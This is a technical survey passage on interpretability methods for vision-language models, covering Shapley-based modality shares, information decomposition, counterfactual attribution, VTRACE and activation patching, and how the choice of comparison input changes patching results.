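Researchers first measured a model's reliance on an image by removing the image and recording the drop in accuracy. Two such studies disagreed about whether models relied more on text or on images, and *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) cites this disagreement as a reason to stop using accuracy. If a model is wrong both with and without the image, the drop is zero, even if the image misled it. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will probably still reject the caption when the photograph is missing, so the drop is again zero.

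MM-SHAP instead computes a Shapley value φ for every word and patch, and defines

text share = Σ over words |φ| / Σ over words and patches |φ|

Absolute values count a feature's contribution whichever way it pushes the answer, so two patches with values of 3 and −3 add 6 to the image's total even though their contributions cancel. The measure has no separate term for the interaction between image and text because the Shapley values already divide it among the features. By this measure, CLIP used both inputs about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and ALBEF relied more on the text.

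Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied the measure to four models that generate answers and found text shares of 85% to 97% on visual questions. These shares don't show that the image hardly mattered, because masking words can remove the question itself, which would change most answers.

A direct test supports this caution. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to name the digit in an image paired with an unrelated number in text. MM-SHAP gave the text 55% of the credit on average and ranked the image first for only 28% of inputs. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) introduced InterSHAP, which treats each modality as a single feature and scores their interaction separately. InterSHAP did much better on the digit test,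 assigning 91.2% of the credit to the image, 1.8% to the text and 7.0% to the interaction, and ranking the image first every time.

InterSHAP's figures for whole datasets need more careful interpretation, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel out. *MSCR* (2026) defines these figures by averaging the signed effects over all examples and then taking the absolute value. An interaction of 3 in half of the examples and −3 in the other half would therefore come out as zero.

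For a single answer, an interaction near zero can mean either that the inputs work independently or that redundancy and joint effects cancel out. Partial information decomposition separates these cases, but only across a dataset. It divides the information that the inputs carry about the model's answers into four parts: information available from either input (redundancy), only from the image, only from the text, and only from the two together (synergy). *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) estimated these parts for 26 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The part unique to the image was always small, as expected, because an image without its question rarely determines which option to choose. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 relied more on information unique to the text.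 *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found broadly the same patterns in 20 models.

Xiu and colleagues describe the method as correlational, but they checked it by removing the image. Models with more synergy tended to lose more accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.46 and 0.40 on the two benchmarks that depended more on knowledge from the language side. But more synergy doesn't always mean that a model combines its inputs better. When *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) blocked attention from the question to the image in LLaVA models, synergy rose, which the paper interprets as a less efficient way of processing the two together.

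### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

A modality share does not show whether the model's reliance on that modality was appropriate. A model that diagnoses pneumonia mainly from an X-ray may be using the image of the lungs or a hospital's stamp in the corner. Hasić and colleagues developed Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) to connect the shares with specific edits that change the prediction.

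CMA compares the original image and text with edited versions of them. One diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, edits the image. Another replaces sentences in a report or lines in a record. CMA generates many candidates and favours those that make the original answer less probable, using the classifier's scores but not its gradients. It accepts an edited pair only if the predicted class changes and the new class persists after the image diffusion model adds noise to the edited image and reconstructs it. Among the accepted pairs, CMA prefers those closest to the original.

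CMA then runs the four combinations in the X-ray table, using the edited image and text as the replacements, and computes the same three terms from the log-odds of the original answer. If it has kept several edited pairs, it averages over them. The terms always add up to the difference between the original and edited scores. For display, CMA converts their absolute values to percentages, which in the X-ray case would be 33% image, 17% text and 50% interaction.

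The result depends on which edit the search finds. CMA may change one or both inputs. If it edits only the X-ray, the note is identical in all four runs, so the text effect and the interaction are zero by construction and the image receives 100%. This shows that changing the image was enough to change the answer, but not that the note was irrelevant, because editing the note might also have changed it. The search uses the classifier's scores to propose and select text edits, but only to select image edits, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this can affect which pairs it finds.

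To decide which predictions people should review, CMA compares each one with a reference set of inputs to the same classifier. It puts the three signed terms on a common scale and measures the distance to the 25th-nearest profile in the set. The larger the distance, the more unusual the prediction. With n reference inputs, its rank is

α = (1 + number of reference inputs at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

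and CMA flags it if α is at or below a threshold such as 0.10. The reference sets in the tests contained four examples of each shortcut. Looking as far as the 25th neighbour keeps such a small group from making its own members appear normal.

Hasić and colleagues tested this on classifiers built on Gemma 3 4B, after planting shortcuts in the training data. In handwritten digits with text records, a small marker in the corner of the image indicated the digit 0, and in a separate setting a line beginning "Site:" indicated the class. In X-ray studies with written reports, a hospital marker on the image indicated "abnormal". They kept only test cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut against the other evidence.

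| Planted shortcut | Inputs that contain it | Cases flagged at α ≤ 0.10 | Overlap between CMA's edit and the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| corner marker on digit images | 2% | 100% | 0.97 |
| "Site:" line in the text record | 2% | 73.8% | 1.00 |
| hospital marker on X-rays | 6% | 100% | 0.84 |

The overlap is the area the edit and the shortcut share, divided by the area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. The detection scores (AUROC) were 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut case looks more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. There were no false alarms at the 0.10 threshold. Raising it to 0.20 caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts but also flagged 4.4% of the normal digit inputs and 6.7% of the normal X-rays.

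InterSHAP, which doesn't generate edits, had detection scores of 0.985 and 1.000 under the same procedure. Successful detection therefore seems to come from treating image, text and interaction separately, with the generated edits adding little. The edits do help find the shortcut within the image, where the best competing method had overlaps of only 0.56 and 0.15. In one case, the classifier read a 7 as a 0. Removing the corner marker changed the prediction to 7, while editing only the text left it at 0.

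These tests were small, with at most 15 cases per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays, so a perfect score on the X-rays is weak evidence about rare failures. They also favoured the method because the shortcuts were uncommon by design. If half of the abnormal X-rays had carried the hospital marker, reliance on it would have been part of the classifier's normal profile, and CMA might not have flagged it. An unusual profile may also belong to a legitimate but unusual patient, and an edit that changes the prediction may be medically implausible. Each input takes 45 to 71 seconds on one GPU, which suits audits better than live monitoring.

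CMA also works with a commercial model if its interface returns probabilities for the answer choices. On 47 dermatology cases, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash's average text share rose from 29.8% for the shortest descriptions to 52.7% for the longest, while its image share fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. This shift is consistent with longer descriptions containing more of the evidence, but the true shares for these cases are unknown. The interaction accounted for 28% to 38%, so dividing the measured effects between image and text alone would have meant assigning about a third of them by convention.

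### Following evidence through written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the image may matter more for the reasoning than for the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank found that the text's share of influence was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when their models wrote explanations, with the larger declines in step-by-step reasoning. Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, traces an image's influence through the words a model writes and also ranks image patches and prompt words on one scale.

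VTRACE starts with a weight W(i,j) for each pair of an earlier token i and a later token j. Attention adds a vector to the hidden state at j, and part of this vector comes from i. VTRACE subtracts from i's part the average for its modality, so that what all patches share doesn't count. It then measures how far the remainder points in the same direction as the whole vector added at j, sets negative values to zero, and averages over the layers. A large weight means that i supplied much of what attention added at j, but not that this addition favoured the word the model went on to write.

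VTRACE divides all the weights by the largest one, which gives a matrix Ŵ, and adds up the paths of every length:

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. Ŵ contains the direct links, Ŵ² contains the paths through one intermediate token, and higher powers contain longer paths. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward through the sequence. γ sets the weight given to longer paths, and its default value of 1 applies no discount.

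Take the officer's cap again, with invented weights. Suppose its patch has a weight of 0.3 on "wearing", 0.5 on "badge" and 0.01 on the answer. "Wearing" has 0.6 on the answer and 0.2 on "badge", and "badge" has 0.4 on the answer. The total is then

R(cap, answer) = 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.414

The strongest single path, through "badge", accounts for only 0.2 of this. With the real weights, adding up all paths moved the patch from 164th place to 2nd. To score a token, VTRACE multiplies its total influence on the chosen part of the response by 1 plus the total influence it receives from earlier tokens. Tokens later in the input have more predecessors, so their position may raise their scores.

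The sums still favour text heavily. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, the image received 0.7% of the answer's credit from direct links, 6.2% from paths of up to eight links and 8.5% from all paths. To make patches and words comparable, VTRACE calibrates their totals. It replaces the image, the text or both with padding, and measures how much the log-probability of the original response falls. If these losses are D(image), D(text) and D(both), the Shapley value of the image is

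φ(image) = ½ · [D(image) + D(both) − D(text)]

and the text's value follows by exchanging the two. With losses of 5, 4 and 6, as in the X-ray case, the values are again 3.5 and 2.5. Suppose the uncalibrated scores add up to 10 for the patches and 90 for the words. VTRACE multiplies every patch score by (3.5 / 2.5) × (90 / 10) = 12.6, which raises the image total to 126 and its share to 58%. The order among the patches stays the same. If either Shapley value is zero or negative, VTRACE skips the calibration.

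Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on Qwen3-VL 8B. For the results in the table, each method ranked image patches and words together in a single list. VTRACE's result is before the slash, and the best result among the other methods is after it.

| Benchmark | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.581 / 0.554 | 0.180 / 0.204 |
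| MathVista | 0.647 / 0.574 | 0.178 / 0.241 |
| MMMU | 0.660 / 0.629 | 0.159 / 0.178 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.619 / 0.584 | 0.181 / 0.212 |
| MathVerse | 0.606 / 0.568 | 0.187 / 0.241 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.571 / 0.530 | 0.207 / 0.255 |

VTRACE does not score best in every test. On InternVL3.5 8B, for example, a simple method that multiplies attention maps across layers had a slightly better insertion score for the image patches of VisualPuzzles, 0.622 against VTRACE's 0.617. Most of VTRACE's advantage comes from following indirect paths. Its average insertion score for the joint ranking falls from 0.610 to 0.470 when it ignores them, but only to 0.602 when the calibration is left out.

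Calibration is the only step of VTRACE that intervenes on the model. It uses three additional runs with altered inputs to determine the overall balance between image and text. The other steps only read states from an ordinary run, so the causal evidence for the order of the patches has to come from the insertion and deletion tests. These tests remove or restore patches in up to 20 groups, so they support the ranking as a whole but not the exact position of any one patch. Showing that the officer's cap mattered would still require covering it.

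Yuan and colleagues also blurred patches one at a time in four examples and compared the effects with the methods' rankings. In two of them, VTRACE's top fifth of patches captured 50% and 42% of the measured importance, against 46% and 35% for the best alternative. It tied in the third and did slightly worse in the fourth, where it also highlighted a player and the edge of a table. They conclude that VTRACE can miss important parts of the image if the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect them. This is a real risk, since Osaka and colleagues found that visual information can reach a model's answer without passing through the text it writes.

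## Following a visual feature through the model with activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. It can trace how the influence of part of a photograph travels through the model, whereas covering that part can show only that it affected the answer.

### Three runs and a score

Suppose the question is "Is there a dog in the image?" and the output measure is the logit difference between "yes" and "no". In the clean run, the model receives the original photograph, and the experimenter saves its internal states. In the corrupted run, it receives the same question with a photograph from which an editor has removed the dog. In the patched run, it receives the edited photograph again, but the experimenter overwrites one state with its saved value from the clean run. This might be the output of layer 12 at the visual tokens where the dog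 was. All later layers then compute from the mixture. With invented figures:

| Run | Photograph | State at the chosen place | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | with the dog | its own | 3 |
| corrupted | dog removed | its own | −2 |
| patched, restoring | dog removed | from the clean run | 1 |
| patched, damaging | with the dog | from the corrupted run | 2 |

The recovery score is the share of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run that the patch restores:

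recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6

The experimenter repeats the patched run for other layers, positions and components to get a map of scores. Each score's numerator is the indirect effect and its denominator is the total effect. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this ratio with logit differences, while many other papers use probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, the probabilities of "yes" in the clean, corrupted and patched runs are 95%, 12% and 73%, which give a score of 0.73 instead of the 0.6 from logit differences. Scores from papers that use different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

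The score is also unreliable when the edit barely changes the logit difference. If removing the dog lowers the difference by only 0.1, any patch that raises it by 0.1 counts as a full recovery. Vankadaru and DuTell avoid this in their patching experiments by keeping only items on which the edit changed the logit difference by at least 0.5. Adding the scores of successive layers is also misleading, because layer 13 mostly holds what layer 12 passed on, and both can score 0.6 for the same evidence.

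### Restoring and damaging

Restoring tests whether the clean state is sufficient to bring back the answer, and damaging, which puts the corrupted state into the clean run, tests whether the clean state is necessary. In the example, restoring closes 60% of the gap, but damaging opens only 20% of it. The vision encoder may have spread evidence of the dog to neighbouring tokens, which keep the answer at "yes" when the dog's own tokens are corrupted.

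Restoring activations also tends to favour late components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Damaging the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion. When both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron alone repairs the completion, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the results of the earlier steps. A high recovery score in a late layer therefore doesn't mean that the earlier layers contributed little.

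*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a clean state may be incompatible with the corrupted context it is patched into. It recommends also running ablations and patching in unrelated states as controls.

### What a high score says about the image

The first two runs show that the dog affected the answer, since removing it lowered the logit difference by 5. The patched run shows that, at layer 12, the dog's tokens held enough of the difference between the two photographs to close 60% of that gap. Separating the effect of the dog's shape from that of its fur or lead requires a different corrupted image, such as one missing only the lead. If the corrupted image is entirely noise, a high score at the last token shows only that some visual information has reached that token.

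The same principle applies to the prompt's wording. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* keeps the recoloured image fixed and copies states between the runs for its "here" and "usually" questions, so its patches trace the effect of the prompt, not the pixels.

Some high scores are inevitable because of the model's architecture. In models like LLaVA, the image enters the language model only through the visual tokens, so restoring all of them before the first layer recreates the clean run exactly. Restoring the last position after the last layer recreates the clean prediction for the next word, because the model computes its logits from that state alone. Patching is useful for finding where the influence moves from the visual tokens to the last position.

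Vankadaru and DuTell looked for this point in eleven models. They turned each image grey and copied states from the grey run into the clean run, one of eight layer bands at a time. In the first band, patching the image positions reproduced the whole effect of the grey image, and patching the answer position had no effect. In the late bands these results were reversed, though less completely in three models. The effect of patching the answer position overtook that of patching the image positions between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. On nine models they repeated the test with images that agreed with the prior, and the crossover came in the same band or the next one. The models therefore seem to use the same route whether or not the image is surprising.

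### The first tool, for BLIP

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Palit, Pandey and colleagues built the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. They took a method for locating facts in text-only models and adapted it to BLIP, which uses the image to encode the question and then passes the result to an answer decoder. BLIP answered 80% of their colour questions correctly but only 26% of location questions and 3% of number questions (partly because it wrote digits where the dataset had words), so they traced only colour questions.

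They corrupted the image by multiplying the vectors of all 577 patches by random noise. They then restored one token's state in one layer at a time and averaged the recovery over 200 questions. In the question encoder, only the last of the twelve layers had a large effect, while in the decoder the last three layers had the largest effects.

Palit and colleagues say the late peak may appear because the image does not matter until the final layers, or because the final layers override weaker contributions from earlier ones. BLIP's design suggests a third explanation. Each encoder layer takes in the image vectors again through cross-attention, and those vectors stay corrupted during the patched run. A state restored in the fifth layer passes through seven more layers that mix noise back into it, while a state restored in the last layer goes straight to the decoder. The late peak could therefore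 appear even if the early layers contribute useful visual information in an ordinary run.

### Fine-grained Cross-modal Causal Tracing

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, examined many more places in the model. They showed LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat 500 photographs from COCO, asked whether an object visible in each one was present, and measured the probability of "yes". For the corrupted run they added random noise to the whole image, a choice that other researchers dispute.

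They sorted the positions in the sequence into seven types. There are visual tokens before the object, on it and after it, text tokens near the boundary with the image, the words that name the object, later text tokens, and the last token. For each type they restored the attention output, the MLP output or the whole hidden state in one layer. With 32 layers, this makes 7 × 3 × 32 = 672 combinations per model. The strongest effects appeared in these places:

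| Component restored | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention output | | last token | |
| MLP output | visual tokens on the object | words that name the object | last token |
| hidden state | visual tokens (layers 0–10) | transition around layer 14 | last token (layers 18–31) |

Li and colleagues conclude that the middle layers combine image and text, mainly through attention at the last token. In a separate measurement on 3,000 questions, the last token's attention to the object and to its name rose sharply around layer 15. The pattern in the hidden-state row is partly inevitable, because the influence must start at the visual tokens and end at the last position. The attention and MLP rows are more informative, because each component's output contains only what it adds in that layer. For LLaVA-1.5, Vankadaru and DuTell place the crossing at 58% of depth,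 around layer 18 or 19, which fits the start of the late range in the table.

One weakness is that the correct answer was always "yes", so a patch that merely made the model more likely to answer "yes" would look like restored perception. Questions about absent objects would help tell the two apart.

Li and colleagues used the scores to design a remedy for hallucinations, called Intermediate Representation Injection. It takes the last token's attention outputs from the three layers with the highest recovery scores and adds them to later layers, chosen from the ten highest-scoring ones. If a(l) is the attention output in layer l and R(k) is the recovery score of source layer k, the new output is

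a′(l) = a(l) + λ · Σ over source layers k < l of R(k) · a(k)

The method then rescales a′(l) to the length of a(l) and treats the MLP outputs the same way. The constant λ sets the strength of the change. The method requires no training, and it increased the time per generated token on LLaVA-1.5 only from 36.0 to 36.5 milliseconds.

On the hardest part of POPE, a set of questions about whether objects are in a picture, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 81.0% to 84.8% on Qwen-VL-Chat. A score for invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's longer descriptions fell from 52.8 to 34.6. Newer models gained less on POPE: accuracy rose from 88.5% to 89.0% on Qwen2-VL 7B and from 86.7% to 87.7% on InternVL2 8B.

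These gains support the middle-layer account better than the individual recovery scores. When Li and colleagues injected only into the first ten layers, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 78.5%, slightly worse than with no injection. With the last ten layers, it was 80.4%. When they used the selected layers but didn't weight them by recovery score, accuracy was still 84.4%, less than a percentage point below the full method.

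### Patching the blue banana

The blue banana comes from Visual CounterFact, which Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. They chose objects with a well-known colour and collected photographs of them on white backgrounds. For each object, they picked a new colour from the five that a model rated least likely among common colours. They changed the hue inside the object's outline but kept its texture and shading. The two versions of a photograph differ almost only in colour, so they are well suited to patching. The dataset also has pairs that reverse the usual sizes of two objects.

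Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched nine of their ten models, leaving out BLIP-2, on 100 colour images each. They ran each model on the recoloured image and replaced states at one layer with those from its run on the ordinary image. This damaging patch tests whether the model still answers "blue" when the states produced by a blue banana are replaced. The table shows how many of the 100 answers changed from the pictured colour to the usual one.

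| Model | All positions | Visual tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| InternVL2 26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Patching only the last token flipped between 0% and 1% of cases. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the last-token method, which is standard for text-only models, fails here because visual information is spread over many tokens. They also take the results of patching whole sequences as evidence that the patched layers drive the decision.

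The whole-sequence result is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the states at every position come from the yellow banana, all later computation is identical to the run on the yellow banana, and so is the answer, whichever layer is patched. The flip rate therefore measures how often the two photographs lead to the expected pair of answers, not how important the chosen layer is. Because the inserted states come from a photograph of a yellow banana, it is also unsurprising that none of the 900 patches flipped an answer from the usual colour to the pictured one, a result Nooralahzadeh and colleagues stress.

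The last-token result probably reflects timing. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the patch was applied at layer 12 of 32, well before the crossing that Vankadaru and DuTell found at 58% of depth. At that point the last position contains little colour information, and later attention heads can still read "blue" from the unpatched visual tokens. Interventions at the last position can still work in multimodal models. Golovanevsky and colleagues took the difference between the last token's states for "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" and added it at that position. This moved 92.5% of colour predictions from the usual colour to the pictured one. Unlike the patch from the yellow banana, which changed the evidence, this intervention in effect changed the question the model was answering.

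Patching the visual and text tokens separately is more informative, because the unpatched group keeps its states from the blue banana. In the three larger models, patching only the visual tokens is enough to produce every flip. In Qwen2-VL 7B, it produces 57 of the 82. Patching only the text tokens produces none, so the other 25 flips seem to need both groups, which suggests that some of the colour information has already reached the text positions.

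This split depends on the question. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, gave Qwen3-VL 4B one image but replaced the text tokens' states in all layers with those from a run on a second image, so the text and visual tokens favoured different answers. The table shows how often the model followed the text tokens.

| Question | Drawings of coloured shapes | Photographs |
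|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% | 3.3% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Where in the image is the object? | 0% | 89.9% |

For spatial relations, the visual information had moved to the text tokens, and the last token retrieved it from them. Naming an object resembles naming its colour, and the model used the visual tokens directly for that task. But when the prompt listed the possible answers, the text tokens gained influence there too.

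Salazar and colleagues then replaced the image with noise and restored the text tokens' states from the original run. The model named the object correctly in all the drawings and 81.9% of the photographs, even though the text tokens had hardly influenced its answer before. The text tokens evidently held enough information to identify the object, but the model didn't normally depend on it. Restoring states can thus reveal a route the model can use without showing that it normally does.

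### Do models see what they fail to report?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that models usually encode the colour but fail to use it. They base this on the probes and on how far recolouring shifted the hidden states. The shift was similar whether or not the pictured colour determined the answer, with a ratio between 0.81 and 1.20 in all ten models. They acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a better test. The similar shifts could partly reflect that the object is "oddly coloured" rather than that it is "blue".

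Also, many of their failures were apparently correct answers. They count a case as a failure if the usual colour has the higher logit in the last layer. By this measure, InternVL2 8B succeeds on only 58% of the recoloured images, but in their steering experiment its accuracy on 293 of the same images was 83.6% before any intervention. In tests by Golovanevsky and colleagues, three models answered more than 80% of questions about recoloured objects correctly, only 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points below their accuracy on the ordinary versions. The remaining errors were typically disagreements over the name of a hue, such as gold or orange, and had little to do with the language prior.

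The patching experiment is inconclusive because it turned answers that followed the image into answers that followed the prior. Correcting existing errors would be a more direct test, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attempted with steering. They averaged the hidden states separately for recoloured and ordinary images, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and added a multiple of it at every position. A second version used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a state into many separately adjustable features. The figures below are for the best of five layers, so they are somewhat optimistic.

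| Model | Accuracy before | With the direction | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 86.0% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| InternVL2 8B | 83.6% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 88.4% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

Adding the direction corrected 6, 16 and 11 answers respectively, between about 15% and a third of the errors, and spoiled 2, 6 and 1. In the corrected cases, the model plausibly had usable information but didn't act on it. In the rest, the intervention may have been too crude, or the information may have been missing. The test also contained only recoloured images, so the gain could come from a general push toward unusual colours, which could reduce accuracy on normally coloured images. Vankadaru and DuTell found a similar trade-off on ordinary photographs with yes/no questions. Injecting a direction derived from the model's text-only answer raised accuracy by 3 to 14 points where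 the image contradicted that answer, but lowered it by 3 to 12 points where the image agreed, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence outside recoloured images. They asked LLaVA-1.6 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 natural photographs. Their probe uses the states of the object's visual tokens to rank words, and they check whether the correct word, such as "red", ranks above its rivals. They estimate that the necessary evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Their lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%, which rest on an assumption about how the probe behaves when they add noise to the object.

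Veikherman and colleagues also tested an intervention that increased the attention of all text tokens to the object. It corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with detectable evidence remained.

Seeing also isn't always separate from deciding, because the quality of a poor picture helps determine whether a model answers from the image or from its prior expectations. Vankadaru and DuTell tested pictures of unlikely scenes, such as a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder instead of a parrot. In the seven tests that blurred the image at a fixed input size, the strongest blur reduced the share of answers that followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong. Sharpening the object in an already clear picture didn't help, so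 for clear pictures the obstacle probably does lie inside the model.

The claim is still unproven for errors about whether an object is present. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) studied such errors in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 by converting the last token's middle-layer states into words. In 68% to 91% of the errors, the correct answer ranked first in at least one of these layers. But this happened for at least 95% of the wrong "no" answers and fewer than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers. A default "yes" in the middle layers would produce the same pattern without any evidence from the image.

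Zhang also patched single positions in these layers, which corrected at most one error in about 50 pairs at any position and layer. Zhang infers that the readable answer doesn't drive the output. However, the inserted states came from questions with the opposite correct answer, which the model had answered correctly. When the model had wrongly said "no", the inserted state therefore came from a run that also ended in "no", so there was little reason to expect it to produce a "yes". A better source would be a run on the same photograph with the object made easier to see.

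## How the choice of comparison input changes the result

A recovery score depends on the corrupted run as well as the clean one, so a different comparison input can change a component's score even though the component works exactly as before. Suppose an attention head responds to the banana's shape but not to its colour. The question is "What colour is this?", and the clean run on the blue banana gives a logit difference of 4 between "blue" and "yellow". With invented figures, restoring the head's output in three different corrupted runs gives:

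| Comparison input | Logit difference in the corrupted run | After restoring the head | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey image | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| yellow banana | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| blue cup | 8 | 4 | 1 |

When the comparison is the grey image, the head seems to make "blue" less likely, because a banana shape favours "yellow". With the yellow banana, the head seems irrelevant, because both photographs show the same shape. With the blue cup, it accounts for the whole difference, because the photographs differ only in shape. All three scores are correct, but each measures the head's effect relative to a different image.

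### What each comparison input changes

| Comparison input | What else it changes | What it tests for the blue banana |
|---|---|---|
| grey image | every object, edge and texture | whether anything in the picture matters |
| blurred fruit | little of the colour, so it is a poor test of colour | whether fine detail and outline matter |
| Gaussian noise | possibly the normal working of later layers | whether a usable picture matters |
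| real photograph of a yellow banana | pose, light and background | whether the colour matters, along with anything that differs by accident |
| same photograph, edited to yellow | traces of the editing | whether the colour matters |
| "usually" in place of "here" | the task, while the picture stays the same | whether the wording matters |

Leaving out an image and replacing it with a plain grey one can affect a model's answers differently. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a request was safe given a photograph. The requests came in pairs, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge, and a model had to judge both correctly to get the pair right. Of 57 such pairs, Qwen2.5-VL 32B got 43 right with the photograph, 23 with no image and 17 with a grey one. InternVL3 8B got 39, 16 and 23. The grey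 image therefore lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score more than having no image did, but lowered InternVL3's score less.

Researchers can add noise to the pixels or to the visual tokens. Noise on the pixels passes through the vision encoder, which produces the vectors it would produce for any grainy photograph. Noise on the visual tokens bypasses the encoder and can create vectors that no photograph would produce. The language model may then fail because it lacks information about the banana, or because it has never processed such vectors.

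### Evidence from text-only models

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found signs of this kind of disruption. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to, and on unaltered sentences these heads put an average weight of 0.58 on "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made "John" the right answer, and the heads attended to "John" in the same way. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split the heads' attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

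Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads that normally directs the copying. This recovered the full logit difference after the replacement (a score of 1.04), but only 0.49 after the noise. The noise had evidently disrupted more than the information those earlier heads supply, though they call the evidence tentative.

The choice of input also changed where the model seemed to store facts. For prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the effect of restoring MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16 when noise had corrupted the subject. When "The Colosseum" had replaced the subject, the peak almost disappeared. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. In some arithmetic tasks, however, replacement gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend using noise only where no suitable replacement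 exists, because with replacement the model processes an ordinary sentence.

### Changing the question instead of the picture

Basu and colleagues had trouble applying the noise method to images. They studied factual questions about photographs, using LLaVA and a multimodal version of the small language model Phi-2. Their dataset, VQA-Constraints, has 9,700 questions and marks the words that refer to the picture, such as "this building". They added noise to those words and to all of the several hundred visual tokens, whereas the same method usually corrupts fewer than five tokens in text-only models. Restoring MLP or attention outputs after this corruption recovered nothing, even when they restored ten layers at a time.

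An alternative method, MultimodalCausalTrace, leaves the image intact and changes the question. For example, with a photograph of Seattle's Space Needle, researchers replace "Which city is this building located in?" with a question about the Taj Mahal. They then restore outputs from the original run and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" rises. In LLaVA, the largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 1 to 4, at the words that refer to the image, compared with layers 4 to 7 in the text-only model with the same language backbone. Restoring a single layer was enough in LLaVA, while the text-only model needed about five restored at once.

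The pattern was different for questions with a second condition, such as one about a film by "this director" from a particular year. At the words for the second condition, effects appeared across early and middle layers, but only when the experimenters restored at least six layers together. Basu and colleagues conclude that multimodal models retrieve facts from earlier layers than text-only models do, and need more layers when a question sets several conditions.

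This procedure probably does not trace information from the image. Both runs contain the same photograph, and in LLaVA the visual tokens come before the question, so their states are identical in the two runs at every layer. Restoring them would change nothing, even if "Seattle" depended heavily on them. The runs first differ at the replaced words, which makes an effect more likely to appear in early layers. In the railing example, where one word differs, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues recovered the whole effect by restoring that word's state in the first layers, where no other states differed. Basu and colleagues restored MLP outputs instead of whole states, so their early peak wasn't guaranteed, but the early layers still process the changed words first.

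The restored state may nevertheless include some visual information. By layer 3, attention may have brought information about the Space Needle from the visual tokens into the state at "this building". Or that state may contain only a cue to use the picture, which later layers can still access. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Keeping the question the same and replacing the Space Needle with a landmark from another city would test this directly.

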